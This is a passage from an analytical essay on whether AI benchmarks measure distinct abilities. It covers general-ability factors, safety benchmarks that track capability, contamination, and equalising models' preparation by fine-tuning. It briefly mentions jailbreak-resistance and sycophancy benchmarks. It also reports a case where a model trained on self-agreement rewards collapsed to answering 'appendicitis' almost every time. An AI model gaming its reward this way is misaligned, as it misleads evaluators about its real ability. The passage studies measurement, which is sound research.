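To test the argument, Kearns used 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-bench Hard, such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and working out who holds which object after a series of swaps. The tasks correlated at 0.64 on average. After subtracting the score that a model's parameter count would predict, the average was still 0.48, so parameter count explained only part of the agreement. It is an incomplete measure of scale, though, because it leaves out the amount of training data, which may account for some of the remaining correlation.

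In an ordinary factor model with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. The size of the tested models accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor.

The alternative that Kearns proposes, the structured capabilities model, has three parts:

1. Scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of guessing. If b is a model's score and c is the score from guessing, the analysis uses log[(b − c) / (1 − b)], which turns the curve into a straight line.
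2. Size affects each ability: f = w × log(size) + u. Here w is the effect of size and u is how far the model's ability is above or below what its size predicts.
3. The abilities affect the transformed scores, with some error: x = Lf + e.

Model size can affect a score only through an ability, and two models of the same size can differ in ability. Observational scaling laws also relate scale to ability, but they use principal components and so do not include a separate error term e.

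In the new factor model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting, the second on tasks that need a sense of nuance in meaning, such as sarcasm, and the third on tasks that require keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a proxy for model size.

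The results do not fully support this. Kearns also fitted a model that transformed the scores but left out size, and its largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. Adding size made almost no difference to this split, so the transformation must have broken up the dominant factor. All three factors also rise with size, so they still have a common influence. Including size improved the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises complexity, but slightly worsened the measures that do not penalise it.

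Kearns then compared how well the methods predicted scores on tasks they had not used, holding out each of the 19 tasks in turn. For each method, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 tasks and used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the held-out task to fit the relationship between those abilities and scores on that task. Kearns then used this relationship to predict the scores of the top 20%.

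| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The structured model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the two methods were equally good, the structured model would still win at least 12 tasks about 18% of the time. One task, working out when someone could have gone somewhere, accounted for about 70% of the difference in average error. Both methods did far better than size alone, which is stronger evidence that the scores contain information about ability beyond size.

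### The general factor in newer models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and still found a single dominant factor, which explained 75% of the variance.

The share of variance that the first component explains depends on which benchmarks are included. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks and 19 models. Yet HumanEval, a programming benchmark among those five, correlated at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge outside the set. That correlation may be based on as few as five models.

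Most developers of leading models now keep model size secret, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release date instead. The study covered 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. Scores on the benchmarks correlated at 0.79 on average, and parallel analysis found one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first had 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor. Adjusting every score for date lowered the first factor's share to 59.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the true effect of date could be zero or very large.

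Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that involve using software tools. These four did not form a separate factor. Zhu also predicted each of them from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the variance in the held-out scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. This improvement was small but larger than chance would explain. It disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, though these were less accurate overall. The three factors also predicted the eight academic benchmarks better than the average did. A single number therefore summarises a current model well but leaves out some information about most benchmarks, not only these four.

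Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models on a single scale even when they have not taken the same tests. The index also places benchmarks on that scale according to their difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares this to rating chess puzzles as well as chess players.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after the general dimension is accounted for. The first component explained only about half of the variance in the data behind the index. This figure is not directly comparable with those from the other studies, because the benchmarks were more varied than in most of them and Epoch AI had to fill in many missing scores. A second component was only just distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics.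 The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were all OpenAI models.

Epoch AI interprets this component as a result of Anthropic's priorities, since the company had concentrated on coding agents. The general dimension could also result from companies' priorities if most of them try to improve everything at once.

### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. They gave each model a capability score, the first principal component of its results on 12 benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU, and correlated it with the model's rank on each safety benchmark. They scored the safety benchmarks so that higher numbers meant safer behaviour. The main results covered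 26 chat models, for which the component explained 71% of the variance in capability benchmark scores.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotypes | 0.29 |
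| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments about a safety benchmark were a poor guide to its correlation with capability, and recommended that every new safety benchmark report this correlation.

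They treat correlations below 0.40 as low, but 26 models are too few to show reliably whether a benchmark's correlation is above or below 0.40. The 95% confidence interval for the CrowS-Pairs correlation, for example, is roughly −0.12 to 0.61.

A high correlation with general ability is also weaker evidence against a benchmark than Ren and colleagues suggest. Every benchmark in the invented example correlates with it at 0.70 and still measures its own construct. To find out whether TruthfulQA measures anything besides capability, a researcher would need to check whether it agrees with other truthfulness benchmarks among equally capable models.

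Sometimes general ability enters through the scoring rule, and a different rule can keep it out. Ren and colleagues show this for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has the same confidence in every answer, the score is

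(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A lower Brier score is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, while an overconfident model that is right 90% of the time and always 100% confident scores 0.10. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96. A measure based on the calibration term alone correlated with accuracy at only 0.20.

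In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast within R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe records of an agent's actions. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at 0.71. The success rate on safe records alone correlated with MMLU at 0.16. A model could get full marks on the safe records by calling every record safe, so the lower correlation does not make that the better score.

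In newer models, too, some safety scores are only weakly related to capability. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on scenarios about human rights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety. GPT-6.1 Sol led every other model on capability by at least 0.54 points, but its safety score was barely higher than that of Kimi K2.6, which scored more than a point lower on capability.

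### A nuisance or a common cause

Whether to remove general ability from a correlation depends on whether it is a nuisance, such as skill at a test format, that hides how well a benchmark measures its construct, or a real cause of the behaviour in question. If it is a real cause, removing it also removes part of the construct.

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. If truthfulness means honesty, or saying what one believes, then differences in knowledge distort the scores, because a model that sincerely repeats a myth is ignorant but not dishonest. TruthfulQA scores have a correlation of 0.81 with general capability, so capability accounts for about 66% of the variation in the ranking. Two honesty benchmarks that both had this correlation with capability would correlate at 0.66 with each other even if they shared nothing else. If they correlated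 at 0.70, the partial correlation after controlling for capability would be only about 0.13, so their agreement would be very little evidence that either measured honesty.

Truthfulness can also mean saying things that are true. On this definition, knowledge is part of the construct, because a model cannot reliably avoid a misconception unless it knows that the misconception is false. Suppose capability predicts a score of 40% for a weak model and 70% for a strong one, but they actually score 45% and 68%. After adjusting for capability, the weak model looks better, because it scored 5 points above its prediction and the strong model scored 2 points below. But someone who wants fewer false answers should still choose the strong model.

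The name "truthfulness" fits both constructs, so the developer of such a benchmark needs to say which one it is meant to measure. To measure honesty, a researcher could first check which answers a model knows and then test whether it still gives them when pressured to say something else.

*LPS-Bench* (2026) is a harder case. It tests whether agents that operate a computer plan long tasks safely, and models that follow instructions better tend to plan safely more often. General ability is plausibly a real cause, because to avoid a harmful step, an agent has to foresee its consequences. But the trend is clearest among closed models, and *LPS-Bench* names safety training as another likely reason. Developers with the money to build a capable model can also afford to make it safer, which would produce a correlation even if capability had no effect on safety.

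Epoch AI describes the same uncertainty about benchmarks in general. In its "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In its "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not lead to exceptional results in advanced mathematics.

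Adjusting for general ability can hide real differences between models even in the contingent world, where general ability is only a by-product of developers' efforts, because those efforts produce real improvements. If one company works hard on both mathematics and safety, its models are safer than a less careful company's, and the adjustment would remove some of that difference. A partial correlation is good evidence that two benchmarks share something specific, but it can understate how much of the construct they capture.

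The choice matters less when the agreement remains after the adjustment. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, with a test of whether models comply with forbidden requests disguised by jailbreaks. After they adjusted for an index based on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation across 19 models was still 0.72. Resampling developers gave a wide interval, from 0.17 to 0.97, and the index covered only academic knowledge. Even so, academic knowledge is unlikely to explain the agreement, and both tests were designed to measure compliance with harmful requests.

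## Unequal preparation as an explanation of disagreement

Two benchmarks of the same construct can disagree when models are unequally prepared for them, meaning that training has made some models more familiar than others with the kind of task a benchmark sets. Suppose one developer trains a model on many word problems and another trains a model on many logic puzzles. Each model will have an advantage on a reasoning benchmark that uses the kind of task it was trained on, even if the two models reason equally well. Psychologists who test animals have a similar difficulty. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) points out that they have to consider an animal's previous training and its familiarity with the experimental set-up before they can interpret its success.

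In the invented matrix, two reasoning benchmarks in different formats correlate at 0.65, and each set of scores has a variance of 1. Suppose preparation adds 0.50 to the variance of each benchmark, and a model's preparation for one is unrelated to its preparation for the other. The covariance between the benchmarks is still 0.65, but the variance of each is now 1.50, so the correlation falls to 0.65 / 1.50, or about 0.43.

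If preparation for all four benchmarks varies in this way, the correlation between reasoning and knowledge in different formats falls from 0.49 to 0.33. The gap that provides discriminant evidence shrinks from 0.16 to 0.11, which makes it harder to detect.

Correcting for unreliable scores would not solve the problem. A model is just as well prepared on the second run of a benchmark as on the first, so differences in preparation count as reliable variance. The reliability rises from 0.90 to (0.90 + 0.50) / 1.50, or 0.93, so the correction raises the correlation only from 0.43 to 0.46.

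Preparation can also increase agreement. If the same training helped each model equally on both reasoning benchmarks, the extra 0.50 of variance would be shared, and the correlation would rise to (0.65 + 0.50) / 1.50, or 0.77.

### Preparation and leaked test items

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks in training. For example, a developer may include instructions and answers in the pretraining data, rewrite ordinary text as questions and answers, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

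Contamination differs from preparation because it gives the model test items or close variants of them. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), a model may train on the items directly, on paraphrases that a search for matching text would miss, or on another dataset derived from the benchmark. Memorising an item helps a model with that item, whereas preparation also helps it with new items of the same kind.

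Developers can remove leaked benchmark items from the training data and still prepare a model thoroughly for the benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, including those of Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer terminal. The comparison covers identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meanings. Even if it caught every overlap, a model trained on the remaining tasks would have had a lot of practice at terminal work.

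To estimate the effect of preparation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which are models without further training as chatbots, on MMLU and GSM8K. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. The comparison had to allow for the amount of computation used in training, so they fitted the equation

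accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + error

Here r is the accuracy from guessing, C is the amount of computation, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at the same amount of computation.

The newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) every model on the same data for each task, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant.

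The newer models' original lead might still have come from leaked items, so the team changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Researchers usually score these by which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer models had no significant lead. When the team listed the options and had models pick one, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same in both formats, so this lead probably came from skill at multiple choice rather than memory of the items.

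Preparation of this kind acts like the format skill in the invented matrix, raising agreement only between benchmarks in the same format.

### When every competitor trained for each test

Unequal preparation used to be less of a problem, because a benchmark usually came with a training set and every competitor trained on it, as with ImageNet, the best-known case. When Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet models on one set of new photographs in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), none of the 13 most accurate models moved by more than one place in the ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that the ranking stays much the same under different scoring rules, such as allowing a model five guesses instead of one.

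Those models had all trained on ImageNet, and the new photographs covered the same categories. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) used a test that differed much more from ImageNet. Their dataset has 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each, like the ImageNet competition, but shares none of its categories. A program chose the pictures by how well their captions on the web matched a dictionary definition, and nobody checked the labels.

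Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on ImageNot and compared them with published ImageNet models. The designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. The best design scored about 85% on ImageNet and about 60% on ImageNot, but each design's accuracy relative to AlexNet's was nearly the same on both, with a Pearson correlation of 0.99.

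An experimenter who knows the expected ranking could keep adjusting a design until it landed in the expected position. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt set the same tuning budget for every design in advance and allowed wider adjustments only if a design failed to train. But the nine designs span a decade of rapid progress, and this wide range makes agreement easier. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, many of the best designs performed too similarly to separate. Salaudeen and Hardt also mention that Simon Kornblith and colleagues found less stable rankings on some small, older image datasets.

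The identical order does not mean that ImageNot accurately measures what any one model can do. Many of its labels are wrong, and a model loses credit whenever it correctly identifies a mislabelled picture. Salaudeen and Hardt limit their conclusion to comparisons between designs and warn against treating scores as measures of capability.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, did a similar study with text. They used 32 benchmarks in which a model finds the answer to a question in a given passage, and 20 modelling approaches (each a design and a way of training it) from 2016 to 2020. They trained every approach on each benchmark's own training set, then tested it on that benchmark's test items. They ran six settings for each combination, for a total of 3,840 experiments.

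Six of the benchmarks consist of questions and passages that people wrote. They emphasise different skills. DROP, for instance, requires arithmetic, and HotpotQA requires combining several facts. Even so, the Kendall correlations between the six ranged from 0.69 to 0.94 and averaged 0.84. The correlation between HotpotQA and SQuAD, which has more straightforward questions about Wikipedia passages, was 0.92.

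The amount of training data mattered little as long as every approach received the same amount. When Liu and colleagues cut SQuAD's training set from about 88,000 questions to 20,000, the new ranking of approaches correlated at 0.94 with the original. With only 1,000 questions, the correlation was 0.77.

### What the artificial tests imply

Liu and colleagues also included benchmarks made by programs that blanked out words in existing text. Filling in a blank often requires guessing from context, while the answers to SQuAD questions are stated in the passage. Yet the five fill-in-the-blank benchmarks had correlations with SQuAD of between 0.79 and 0.88.

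The team then made tests that resembled ordinary reading even less. In FuzzySyntheticQA, each passage is 150 words chosen at random. The question repeats the words around the answer, with some replaced, moved or removed, and the model has to find the missing word. This test ranked the ten approaches that did not use pretraining in nearly the same order as SQuAD did.

FuzzySyntheticQA agrees with SQuAD even though it is made of random words and does not test reading comprehension. The agreement probably arose because a model can answer many SQuAD questions by finding the part of the passage that uses similar words, and the older approaches differed mainly in how well they did this. The agreement is therefore better evidence about what affected SQuAD scores than about the validity of FuzzySyntheticQA. It also shows that agreement with an accepted benchmark is, on its own, weak evidence that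 a new benchmark measures comprehension.

SQuAD and FuzzySyntheticQA agreed until Liu and colleagues added the ten pretrained approaches. Pretraining greatly improved scores on SQuAD but did not help on FuzzySyntheticQA, a difference that the earlier choice of models had hidden. A second artificial test, WikidataSyntheticQA, agreed with SQuAD across all 20 approaches. Its passages are ungrammatical strings of facts from a database, but answering often requires knowing, for example, that NASA is a space agency or that "employer" is the reverse of "employee". Liu and colleagues suggest that pretrained models are better at using such relations.

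Some artificial tests did not agree with SQuAD at all. On bAbI, a set of simple tasks about an imaginary world, most approaches either got nearly everything right or did little better than guessing, so there were few differences to compare. Equal training does not guarantee agreement even when scores are well spread. Sun and colleagues trained every model for each test of compositional generalisation, and the tests still disagreed.

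### Giving language models the same preparation

Most developers of language models train them on huge collections of text from the web and release them without a common training set for each test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to restore equal preparation by fine-tuning every model for each benchmark before testing it. They used 24 benchmarks and 61 open models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters. For each combination of model and benchmark, the procedure was:

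1. Fine-tune the model on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training items, going through them five times. Do this separately at three learning rates, which control how much the model changes at each step.
2. Choose the best resulting version by testing it on separate validation items.
3. Test that version on the benchmark's test items, without worked examples in the prompt.

This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. The fine-tuning used a low-compute method that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If fine-tuning did not improve a model, the team kept its original score.

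Zhang and colleagues then ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings for all 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average Kendall correlation was 0.52 for the original models and 0.76 after fine-tuning, which means that the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12%. The correlation rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, changed the most, with its average correlation with the other benchmarks rising from 0.23 to 0.74.

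Both exceptions involved Social-IQA, which tests common sense about social situations. Its correlation with MathQA fell from 0.74 to 0.67, and its correlation with CommonsenseQA fell from 0.72 to 0.59, even though Zhang and colleagues classified CommonsenseQA as a test of the same ability.

The choice of benchmarks may have slightly favoured the method. The team excluded five benchmarks because fine-tuning failed to improve more than a fifth of the models. They also excluded one whose original ranking correlated negatively with almost all the others, but including it would have lowered the starting figure of 0.52.

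Noise in the test scores does not explain the improvement. On the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test items, the average correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.80. When Zhang and colleagues counted models as tied unless their difference was statistically significant, it rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

Alternatively, fine-tuning may have created a new ranking based on how easily models learn from it. To check this, the team measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text, on documents from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. Among base models, perplexity rankings before fine-tuning had an average correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings afterwards. This is good evidence that the benchmark rankings reflect something the base models already had. For models that developers had trained to follow instructions, the correlation was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute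 this to instruction training, which tends to improve benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

Fine-tuning probably fixed more than unequal preparation. The eight Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters but had the same training data, so none had more practice material than another. Their benchmark rankings still had an average correlation of only 0.25 before fine-tuning, compared with 0.88 afterwards. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that Pythia models did no better than guessing on MMLU and GSM8K. The correlation likely rose because fine-tuning taught the models the tasks well enough for their differences in size to affect the scores. Some of the average rise from 0.52 to 0.76 may have the same cause.

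The agreement also depended heavily on the range of model sizes. Among models with seven to eight billion parameters, the average correlation rose only from 0.19 to 0.28. Someone choosing between such models would still get very different rankings from different benchmarks.

### Agreement within and between categories

If unequal preparation had been hiding the differences between constructs, fine-tuning should have increased agreement mainly between benchmarks of the same construct. Zhang and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into six categories and published the average correlation within each category and between each pair of categories. Averaging those figures for each category gives the following results:

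| Category | Within it, before | Within it, after | With other categories, before | With other categories, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Common sense | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Question answering | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Physics, biology and chemistry | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Medicine | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
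| Average | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Agreement rose by about as much between categories as within them. For example, the correlation between GSM8K and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 0.53 to 0.82. The average gap between within-category and between-category agreement was 0.05 before fine-tuning and 0.04 afterwards, so the method made benchmarks agree without separating the constructs. A researcher who saw only the rise within categories could mistake it for evidence that the benchmarks measure distinct abilities.

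In the invented matrix, removing unequal preparation also raises agreement between benchmarks of different constructs, from 0.33 to 0.49, but it widens the gap. The gap did not widen in Zhang and colleagues' results, which suggests that the benchmarks within most of their categories have little in common beyond general ability. After fine-tuning, the first principal component accounted for 86% of the variance in scores, up from 70%. The categories also came from the benchmarks' descriptions, so some may group different abilities together.

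Mathematics is a partial exception. Before fine-tuning, its two benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, correlated no more strongly with each other than with benchmarks in other categories. After fine-tuning, they correlated at 0.84 with each other and at 0.72, on average, with the other categories, even though GSM8K requires a written answer and MathQA is multiple choice. But MathQA correlated slightly more strongly (0.85) with CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice benchmark, so it narrowly fails Campbell and Fiske's third criterion.

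### Reinforcement learning at test time

Fine-tuning requires suitable training data. *GDPevo* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes its own, with five training tasks and five test tasks in each of 24 groups. The paper warns that unrelated training tasks would teach the model nothing useful, but that if the tasks demonstrate the test procedure too directly, a better score may show only that the model has reused a template.

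Many benchmarks have no training set at all. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, therefore developed a method that needs only one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely:

1. The model practises on the single question and receives a reward for correct answers. This teaches it the format.
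2. The model answers the benchmark's own questions many times each, without access to the correct answers. The most common answer to each question counts as correct, and the model receives a reward for giving it.

Across a range of open models, this raised the correlation between GSM8K and MathQA from 0.58 to 0.91. GSM8K and GSM-plus-mini, a similar set of word problems, were already closely correlated and remained so. All three benchmarks test mathematics, so the experiment does not show whether their correlations with benchmarks of other constructs also rose.

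The method avoids having to choose a training set, a choice that can greatly affect scores. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, its accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16%. With their method, changing the initial question made a difference of less than 1%. On GSM8K with a small model, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with about 32 times for fine-tuning.

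Practising on the test questions, even without the answers, might give models an unfair advantage on those questions. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the 500 problems and tested them on both halves. Accuracy was almost the same on each half, so the models had not merely adapted to the questions they practised on.

The second stage can fail badly without the first. On a clinical diagnosis benchmark, a model that skipped the initial question learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases, because it received a reward whenever its answers agreed with each other. Majority voting is also unsuitable for code, since two correct programs may look quite different.

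Wang and Heckel also compared a base model for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other teams had trained to reason better. In published results, these versions led by an average of 27 percentage points. The lead almost disappeared after every model went through the procedure, which suggests that much of it came from familiarity with the task. Differences in how the teams ran their tests may also explain part of the original gap. Versions trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, so equal preparation does not remove every difference between models.

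### Potential and the released model

A fine-tuned model differs from the one its developer released. Zhang and colleagues accept this and say their method measures a model's potential, meaning how well it could perform after adaptation. They recommend it for choosing a model to train further, and ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use as it is. Someone who uses a chatbot without changing it needs the results of ordinary testing.

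In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt asks whether one would prefer a worse student who prepared more for an exam or a better student who prepared less. The answer depends on whether the preparation is useful outside the exam. Skill at multiple choice usually isn't, so it makes sense to remove its effect. Practice at mathematical word problems may make a model better at real calculations, in which case removing its effect would hide a difference that matters to users. Adjusting for general ability can also hide such a difference.

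Researchers need to decide whether "mathematical reasoning" means what a released model can do or what it could do after the same training as its rivals. If two benchmarks disagree about released models but agree after the models receive the same fine-tuning, the original disagreement is weak evidence against either benchmark, though the new agreement may reflect only general ability.

Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that fine-tuning makes testing more expensive. They reply that researchers would need fewer benchmarks, because the ranking on one would carry over to others. Their reply is reasonable for someone choosing among models of very different sizes, but it does not help a researcher who wants to know what each benchmark measures. If almost any benchmark gives the same ranking, that ranking cannot show whether a particular benchmark measures mathematics or medicine.

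A more serious practical problem is that some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues reply that "the problem is with the model provider", and that wider use of their method would give companies a reason to make fine-tuning easier. That may be a good reason for companies to change their policies, but until they do, researchers cannot use the method on those models. Wang and Heckel's version has the same limitation because it also requires training the model.

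Researchers without access to a model's parameters can still put worked examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried this on their open models with five examples per benchmark. The average correlation between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.61, an increase a little over a third as large as the one from fine-tuning.

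## What to compare a new benchmark with

Equal preparation removes one reason for two benchmarks to disagree, but it can't show that either is right. Ideally, a developer would check a new benchmark's validity by comparing it with one that researchers have already validated, but there are few of these. About half of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered no evidence of validity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks and graded one as verified and three as flawed. It couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them had been published. Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the fine-tuning study, thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

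Developers check new benchmarks against older ones that may themselves be flawed. They can compare a new benchmark with one they trust, with the average of several, or with evidence that does not come from benchmarks.

### One trusted benchmark

In 2024, a common choice was Chatbot Arena, a website where a user asks a question, sees answers from two randomly chosen models and votes for the better answer. The site uses the votes to give each model an Elo score, a type of rating that comes from chess.

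White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) compared LiveBench with Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard. LiveBench has 1,000 questions in six categories, including mathematics, coding and reasoning. Every question has a known correct answer, and the team planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month so that models could not have trained on them. LiveBench scores correlated at 0.91 with Chatbot Arena scores and at 0.88 with scores on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers.

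The Arena is useful as a reference benchmark because its method is so different from LiveBench's. On the Arena, people write the questions and judge the answers, so the two benchmarks are unlikely to share many flaws. But people's votes measure which answers they prefer. White and colleagues suspected that Google's Gemini 1.5 models did better on the Arena than on LiveBench because people preferred their style. In the study of 21 judges by Norman and colleagues, a benchmark based on people's preferences correlated at only about 0.50 with one based on correct answers.

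Even a correlation of 0.91 is weak evidence that a benchmark measures reasoning if the reference measures reasoning imperfectly. Suppose Arena scores correlate at 0.80 with reasoning ability. A benchmark that correlates at 0.91 with the Arena could then correlate with reasoning ability at anything from 0.48 to 0.98, the range that the other two correlations allow.

By 2026, the Arena, now called LMArena, was one of several prominent scoreboards, and they disagreed about the leading models. *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, a comparison by the software company Improvado, reports that the two models tied on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Fable led on LMArena's leaderboard for agents, and Astra led on Epoch AI's index. Fable's lead was within the margin of error, so the conflict is weaker than it looks. Still, a developer who reported agreement with only one of these scoreboards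 would need to explain the choice.

A school can use dictation as the standard for a multiple-choice spelling test because the school defines spelling as writing words correctly. For a similar reason, Arena votes could be the standard for a benchmark of how much users like a model's answers, but not for a benchmark of reasoning.

### The average of similar benchmarks

Perlitz and colleagues showed that the choice of reference can change the verdict, and averaging over many benchmarks makes the result depend less on any one of them. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, did this for 15 benchmarks, using 11 open models from four families. They sorted the benchmarks into three domains of five: mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding. A benchmark's consistency is its average Kendall correlation with the others in its domain:

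consistency of benchmark i = [1 / (n − 1)] × Σ τ(i, j), summed over every other benchmark j

Here n is the number of benchmarks in the domain. Qian and colleagues call a consistency above 0.7 high, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate, and below 0.4 low. Eleven of the 15 benchmarks had high consistency, and the other four had moderate consistency.

These averages provide no discriminant evidence, because they cover only benchmarks in the same domain. Some of the domains also combine tests of very different abilities. "Knowledge and understanding" includes EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, which correlated more strongly with the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA (0.80) than MMLU-Pro did (0.69), although MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA both test academic knowledge. General ability could easily produce this pattern.

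Near-duplicate benchmarks can also inflate the average correlation. OlympiadBench and OmniMath, two collections of hard competition problems, correlated at 0.99. OlympiadBench's average correlation with its four peers is 0.79 in the published table, but would be 0.72 without OmniMath.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that using benchmarks to evaluate benchmarks is circular. To reduce the problem, they chose widely used benchmarks and added two measures that do not involve other benchmarks:

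discriminability = (standard deviation of scores / average score) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart)

alignment = exp(−12 × inversion rate)

An inversion occurs when a smaller model answers a question correctly and a larger model from the same family gets it wrong. The inversion rate is the share of such comparisons that are inversions, so an alignment of 1 means there were none. A combined score brings the three measures together:

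quality = 0.3 × (consistency + 1) / 2 + 0.3 × discriminability + 0.4 × alignment

The results for mathematics were:

| Benchmark | Consistency | Discriminability | Alignment | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| OmniMath | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| AMC 22–24 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

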